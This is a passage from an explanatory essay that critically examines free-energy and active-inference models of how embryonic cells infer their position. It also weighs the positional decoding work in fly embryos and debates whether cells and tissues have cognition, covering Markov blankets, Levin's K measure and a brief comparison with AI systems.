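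It is much less clear that this supports the model. Pio-Lopez and colleagues predicted only that disturbing dopamine signalling would cause defects, and they say their models are not detailed enough to predict which defects a given disturbance will cause. Many drugs harm embryos at a high enough dose, and thioridazine also acts on other receptors and on ion channels. Edema can result from a weak heart or poor kidney function. The prediction was also less surprising than they suggest, because they cite an earlier survey by Sullivan and Levin in which drugs that act on dopamine and other neurotransmitter pathways had already caused defects in frog embryos.

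Taken literally, the low-precision simulation predicts that the gut should suffer most, because the simulated intestinal cells never differentiated. In the tadpoles, the gut differed least from the controls. The simulation was therefore far from predicting the experiment, although this does not refute a model of eight flatworm cells. The researchers did not measure precision in the embryos, and they tested only one drug at one dose. It would have helped to test an equally toxic drug that leaves dopamine alone, or to try to reverse the defects by restoring dopamine signalling.

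### Reading position in fly embryos

A much sharper test of mistaken inference came from research that did not use the free energy principle. In the 2016 preprint *Optimal decoding of information from a genetic network*, Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues studied how fruit fly embryos establish position from head to tail. *Cell* published the work in 2019.

The mother supplies the egg with chemical signals that control four gap genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. The levels of these genes vary along the embryo and drive the pair-rule genes, which switch on in narrow stripes that outline the later segments. Petkova and colleagues asked what position a cell should infer from its four gap-gene levels, *g*, if it used them as well as possible. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

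$$P(x^* \mid g) = \frac{P(g \mid x^*)\,P(x^*)}{P(g)}$$

Here *x*\* is the position that the levels imply. The researchers obtained the likelihood, *P*(*g* | *x*\*), by measuring normal embryos, so they had no free parameters to adjust, but in the eight-cell model the authors chose the likelihood themselves.

One gene alone usually leaves the position ambiguous. *Krüppel*, for example, peaks near the middle of the embryo, so the same level can occur on either side of the peak. With all four genes, the error fell to about 1% of the embryo's length.

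*Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (2024) explains how disturbed embryos can test whether cells read the gap genes in this optimal way. If they do, altered gap-gene patterns should make cells infer the wrong positions, with systematic and predictable errors. Petkova and colleagues took embryos whose mothers had failed to supply one or two of three signals, in six combinations. They applied the rule from normal embryos to the altered gap-gene levels to predict where the pair-rule stripes would appear.

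In embryos without the maternal protein Bicoid, for example, the gap-gene levels at 55% of the way from head to tail matched those normally found at 67%, where a stripe of the pair-rule gene *eve* belongs. That stripe appeared at 55%. The levels at 23% matched those normally found at 75%, and an extra copy of the seventh stripe appeared at 23%, far forward of its usual place.

Across all six kinds of mutant and three pair-rule genes, the researchers observed 57 distinct stripes that they had predicted. Almost all of these matched their predicted positions to within the variation between embryos. Three other stripes appeared that the researchers had not predicted, and two predicted stripes did not appear. One of the misses involved gap-gene combinations that are rare in normal embryos, so the rule may not have applied there.

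This is good evidence that a malformation can result from a normal reading of abnormal signals, because each of the 57 predictions could have failed, whereas almost any defect in the tadpoles would have counted as a success. *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis* presents the fly study as an example of finding the mathematically optimal solution and using it to predict what an organism does. But the study tests only the perceptual half of active inference, not whether cells move or release signals until their readings match a plan.

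Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Tells Cells What They Are* (2019) described the result as single-cell precision. Erez, Friedman and Nitzan (2026), in *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification*, found that an error of 1% is slightly too large for that. A cell's own gap genes give it about 4.4 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 21 positions, but specifying a unique position for each of the roughly 90 nuclei along the embryo's length requires 6.49 bits. Adding the gap-gene levels of neighbouring cells raised the information to 7.0 bits and made the predictions in mutants moderately less ambiguous.

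Neighbours increased the information in two other systems. In gastruloids, clusters of mouse stem cells that imitate an early embryo, it rose from 4.6 to 6.8 bits, with 5.2 needed. In the developing neural tube of mice, it rose from 4.5 to 6.1 bits, with 5.4 needed, although some positions remained ambiguous.

This brings the fly work closer to the 2015 model, in which cells depend on one another's signals. However, Erez and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the neighbours hold enough information, not that cells use it. *Nonlocal decoding of positional and correlational information during development* (2025) also considers information from beyond the single cell, but assumes perfectly reproducible cell positions and noiseless communication.

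### Fitting the model to an embryo

The dynamic causal modelling that Friston and colleagues proposed in 2015 could test the free energy model in a comparable way. Researchers would record signal concentrations and cell movements in frogs with and without thioridazine, then estimate which precisions best reproduce the recordings. If the model is right, the drug should lower the estimated sensory precision and leave the plan unchanged. The free energy model would also have to explain the recordings better than a model in which the drug simply poisons the cells.

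Pio-Lopez and colleagues did not fit their model to the tadpoles. They describe a similar method, which they call reverse inference, as a future possibility. It would work back from a malformed body to the precision settings that caused it. Their simulations suggest that the final anatomy may not be enough to identify those settings, because both a strong prior and low sensory precision leave cells incompletely differentiated. The course of development would be more informative, because only the cells with the strong prior first go through a stage in which they all behave as intestine.

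## Whether cells that infer have something like a mind

Even a perfect fit between the 2015 model and a real embryo would leave room for disagreement about what it means for a cell to infer its place. It may only be a convenient way to describe chemistry. Levin and several co-authors go further and hold that cells and tissues have a basic form of cognition. One route to that view has four premises:

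1. A cell has a Markov blanket.
2. One can describe anything that has a Markov blanket as minimizing variational free energy.
3. To minimize variational free energy is to infer.
4. Inference that guides action towards a goal is a basic form of cognition.

If all four are true, cells are cognitive to some degree, and so are tissues if they have blankets of their own.

Friston and colleagues make no claim about cognition in cells in their 2015 paper. They write that the surface of a cell "may constitute a Markov blanket", and they present the second premise as a mathematical lemma. They are more guarded about inference, writing that a system's internal states "will appear to engage in Bayesian inference". Pio-Lopez and colleagues come closer to such a claim in their introduction, where they repeat Levin's argument that morphogenesis is a kind of basal intelligence because cells can reach the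 same end by different means. Chis-Ciure and Levin defend the conclusion itself in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, though mostly by pointing to how well cells solve problems.

### Whether the blanket is a real boundary

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, adapt Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and two neighbours may phone the owner if they hear it. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once the owner knows the state of all four, a call from a neighbour gives no more information about whether anything moved.

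Those four things are clearly not a physical surface around the movement. A cell does have a physical surface, its membrane, which is easy to confuse with the statistical tool. Bruineberg's group calls the tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed real boundary between an agent and its surroundings a "Friston blanket". They argue that the success of the mathematics can't establish that Friston blankets exist without further philosophical premises. A biologist may use a network to infer something about a cell even if the cell itself makes no inferences.

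Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the warning but see a continuum between the two readings instead of a sharp divide. That seems fair for cells, whose membranes exist whether or not anyone models them. The dispute matters little to the eight-cell simulation, because the blanket is built into its equations.

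### Whether a blanket guarantees inference

Friston and Levin referred readers to a 2013 paper by Friston for the proof of their lemma. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai showed with a counterexample that the lemma is false when taken at face value.

The literature defines a Markov blanket in two ways. One definition requires that the inside and the outside never influence each other directly. The other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state alone. Biehl and colleagues found systems that meet either condition without the other. The conditions can differ because an earlier state of the blanket may have affected both sides and left them correlated.

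Even when both conditions hold, it doesn't follow that the system performs inference. The derivation requires the gap between the system's belief and the correct Bayesian one to stay constant as the internal and active states vary, and its conclusion is that the gap is therefore zero. But the gap could always be 0.144, the value in the earlier example of a cell with two possible places, and the belief would still be wrong.

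Some later versions of the theory add an assumption that removes certain circulating flows. Biehl's group showed that this assumption, together with the ban on direct influence, leaves the four sets of states in a chain. Signals at a cell's receptors could then affect its interior only through its active states, such as the filaments that move it, which is a poor description of how receptors work.

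In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that, of the critique's observations, "some are correct and none confound the FEP" (free energy principle). They noted that the critique addressed an early formulation, and they distinguished exact from approximate Bayesian inference. Approximate inference allows a gap between its results and those of exact inference, but anyone who relies on this has to specify how large the gap can be before the process should no longer be called inference.

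Biehl's group says the critique does not affect models that assume a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start, and the simulations are models of this kind. But the critique does undermine the claim that a real cell must minimize free energy merely because it has a boundary.

Other critics, Raja and colleagues, argued in 2021 that the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets, and that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts that the argument is valid but denies that such systems lack blankets, because the probability of finding a blanket in a system approaches 1 as the system gains dimensions, if we count "soft" blankets that leak a little. *On Bayesian mechanics* also concludes that essentially all physical systems have them. This defends the first premise, but a property that nearly everything has can't explain what is special about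 a cell.

### Pebbles, thermostats and literal belief

In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) apply the formalism to a pebble on a beach. Its surface molecules are the sensory states, those just beneath are the active states, and the rest are the internal states. Water and other pebbles are the external states. The pebble keeps its form over time, so one can describe it as minimizing free energy and its interior as inferring what lies around it.

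Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) note in a footnote to *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* that a system may behave as if it minimized free energy without computing it. Pio-Lopez and colleagues seem to agree about their own cells. They call talk of beliefs "a purely technical formulation" and say that it applies to large molecules too. Read this way, their statement that a cell believes it belongs in the intestine claims no more about the cell than a similar statement would about a protein.

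For a cell to infer its place in the literal sense, some state inside it would have to represent that place, guide what the cell does, and be capable of being wrong. A thermostat is a harder case than a pebble because it seems to meet these conditions. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, and the bend switches the heating on or off. A match held under the strip makes it bend as if the room were warmer than it is. Either thermostats represent temperature in a minimal way, or representation requires something more.

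According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams thinks a genuine representation must also present its object under a particular aspect. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, even though they are the same planet.

Chis-Ciure and Levin use the flatworms again in their reply. An ionophore, a drug that carries ions across membranes, can change a worm's voltage pattern while leaving the worm with one head and normal head markers. If someone then cuts the worm, it regrows with two heads. The pattern therefore indicates how many heads the worm would build if injured, which can differ from how many it has. They call this a counterfactual representation.

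The worm's pattern is probably their best evidence, because researchers can read it, alter it and predict the outcome. It is good evidence of a stored target, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 also stores a state that does not yet exist, and nothing shows that the worm's pattern presents the body under one aspect rather than another.

### Narrower accounts of cognition and life

Pezzulo, a co-author of the 2015 paper, also co-wrote one of the clearer arguments against using "cognition" broadly. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy argue that cognition requires an ability to detach from the present and consider what would happen under other circumstances. In their view, adaptive flexibility isn't enough, even when an organism prepares for a change before it happens.

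The cells in the 2015 simulation appear to fail this test. Each one weighs eight possible places, but only as rival explanations of the signals it senses now. It follows the slope without ever comparing what it would sense after moving left with what it would sense after moving right.

Friston has drawn lines of a different kind. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, use "particle" for any system with a Markov blanket and sort particles in three ways:

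| Distinction | What separates the two |
|---|---|
| Inert or active | Only active particles have active states |
| Dissipative or conservative | Random fluctuations affect only dissipative particles |
| Ordinary or strange | In strange particles, active states affect internal states only by way of the senses |

A strange particle has to infer its own actions from what it senses. It looks as if it chooses actions that have a low expected cost and provide information. The paper suggests that such particles "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour", but does not say that they are sentient. The cells simulated in 2015 sense their own secretions, but they do not choose actions for the information they would gain.

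Van Es and Kirchhoff had objected to an earlier version of the active–inert distinction, one based on how much a system's internal states vary. That gives only differences of degree, and a large enough shingle beach might vary as much as a bacterium. They prefer autonomy as the criterion, meaning that a system's processes sustain one another and would stop without that support. A cell's metabolism produces its membrane, the membrane lets the cell regulate what enters and leaves, and this exchange feeds the metabolism. A pebble has no such loop. Water moves it and other stones wear it down, but the wear doesn't help maintain the flow of water.

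Van Es and Kirchhoff hope to build autonomy into the free energy framework, but the philosopher Kathryn Nave is less hopeful. According to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, on Nave's 2025 book, the framework extends a tradition that explains both animals and guided missiles by feedback that keeps them stable. Nave argues that organisms are inherently unstable and have to keep producing themselves through metabolism. Her objection applies well to the eight simulated cells, which need no food and cannot die. Real cells do metabolize, so her argument counts more against free energy as an explanation of living things than against minds in cells.

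### Levin's case for minds without brains

Some of Levin's arguments don't depend on Markov blankets. Ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters are older than nervous systems, and cells throughout the body use them to control growth. Pio-Lopez and colleagues point out that tools such as optogenetics, which controls cells with light, work on both neurons and other cells. These similarities are a good reason to try the methods of neuroscience on embryos, but a weaker reason to credit embryos with cognition, because the same components can do different jobs in different arrangements.

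Pezzulo and Levin add that everyone starts as an egg cell, and that embryology has found no step at which chemistry suddenly becomes a mind. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the egg cell has even a slight mind, because a gradual change can begin from nothing. People become tall gradually, for example, without having been slightly tall as newborns.

Levin also changes what it means to call a system cognitive. He and Chis-Ciure treat it as a claim about which methods best predict and control the system, and different observers may reasonably choose different methods. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of methods, from rewiring a system, through resetting its goals and training it with rewards, to persuading it with reasons. Levin used the second method on flatworms when he reset their target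 without editing their genes. This view leaves little difference between literal and as-if belief. A thermostat also has a goal that one can reset, so the view places it low on the scale instead of excluding it.

In 2019 Levin proposed that a self is defined by how far its goals reach in space and time, which he calls its cognitive light cone. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, whereas a person can work to stabilize world food prices over the next century. Pezzulo and Levin add that a system's goals can reach far in space but not in time, as in a honeybee that navigates over long distances but plans only a short time ahead. By "goal" they mean a state that a system steers towards, whether or not it knows it has a goal.

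Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a measure of intelligence. It compares the cost of reaching a goal by blind search with the cost of the organism's own route:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

A *K* of 0 means performance no better than chance, and each additional unit means a tenfold increase in efficiency. An amoeba takes about 100 seconds to follow a chemical gradient for 100 micrometres. Random wandering would take about 17,500 seconds, so *K* is about 2.2.

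Their flatworm figure is far larger. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most planarians within three days, yet by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 genes differ in activity in these heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten of these genes, out of 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> seconds to try them all. The worm took 3.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, which is about 10<sup>21</sup> times faster, so *K* is about 21. The same passage describes the saving as "ten-billion-fold", which would be a *K* of 10 and is presumably a slip.

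The figure depends almost entirely on the imagined blind search. With five genes instead of ten, *K* falls to about 8.6. If each useful change helped a little on its own, the stem cells could test all 2,700 genes separately in one 30-hour round. The real worm would be about 30 times slower than such a search, and *K* would be −1.5. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as its baseline, but they call theirs extravagantly conservative. That is hard to accept, because their blind search gets no feedback.

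A high *K* also doesn't require anything like a mind. A protein chain of 100 units with three possible positions each has about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> arrangements. Trying them at random, at 10<sup>13</sup> a second, would take 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> seconds, yet many proteins fold within a second. That gives a *K* of about 35, well above the flatworm's. Chis-Ciure and Levin might accept this result, since they allow that cognition could begin in molecular networks or materials. It seems more natural to say that *K* measures how far a process departs from blind chance, whatever the cause.

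### When a group of cells counts as one agent

*Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, 2020) explains how many small agents might make up a larger one. Markov blankets can nest, with cells inside organs and organs inside bodies. The 16-cell ball that Palacios and colleagues simulated is a simple case. The surroundings touch its outer cells and affect the central cell only through the cells between, so one can treat the ball as a single system whose blanket consists of cells.

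The group must also encode something about its surroundings. In the visual system, researchers can fully recover information about a stimulus only from many neurons together. In a simulation by Ramstead's team, agents that shared a generative model organized themselves so that the group encoded recoverable information about a set of stimuli. The simulation concerned neurons, but the team extends the account to any group of living systems with a shared model, which would include the cells of an embryo. They claim only a "modest representational capacity" for such systems.

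A shingle beach has a Markov blanket too, so a group that counts as an agent should presumably also do something as a group, such as restore a missing part. Levin's later account of what a group adds is hard to reconcile with the 2015 model. Pezzulo and Levin say that a single cell has tiny goals, and that only a network of electrically connected cells can store a goal as large as a limb. In the 2015 model, every cell contains the plan of the whole body before it exchanges any signals. If the stored plan sets the size of the self, each cell already has a body-sized self, and joining the others does not make that self any larger. One could answer that a cell's goal is only to reach its own place, and that the finished body is a goal of the group alone.

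The flatworms fit the later account better because their altered voltage pattern extends across the tissue. Gap junctions also make it less clear where one cell ends, since they directly connect the interiors of neighbouring cells.

### Extension to artificial systems

In 2026 Hartl, Levin and colleagues extended these ideas to AI. They argue that cells and AI systems both build a space of possibilities, revise it with experience and move through it by reducing error. In a language model, for example, the space is an embedding, which represents pieces of text as points so that the distances and directions between them reflect their meanings. The group also sees this principle in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and in flatworms that adapt to barium. The comparison is broad, since many simple controllers also reduce an error, though an ordinary thermostat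 would not qualify because it doesn't revise its own space. Pezzulo and Levin pay more attention to what engineers have yet to copy from organisms. They recommend machines that have autonomous parts at several scales, assemble themselves from active components and keep rebuilding their abilities. These machines would also exploit their bodies' physical constraints and use constant signalling to keep their parts working towards shared goals.
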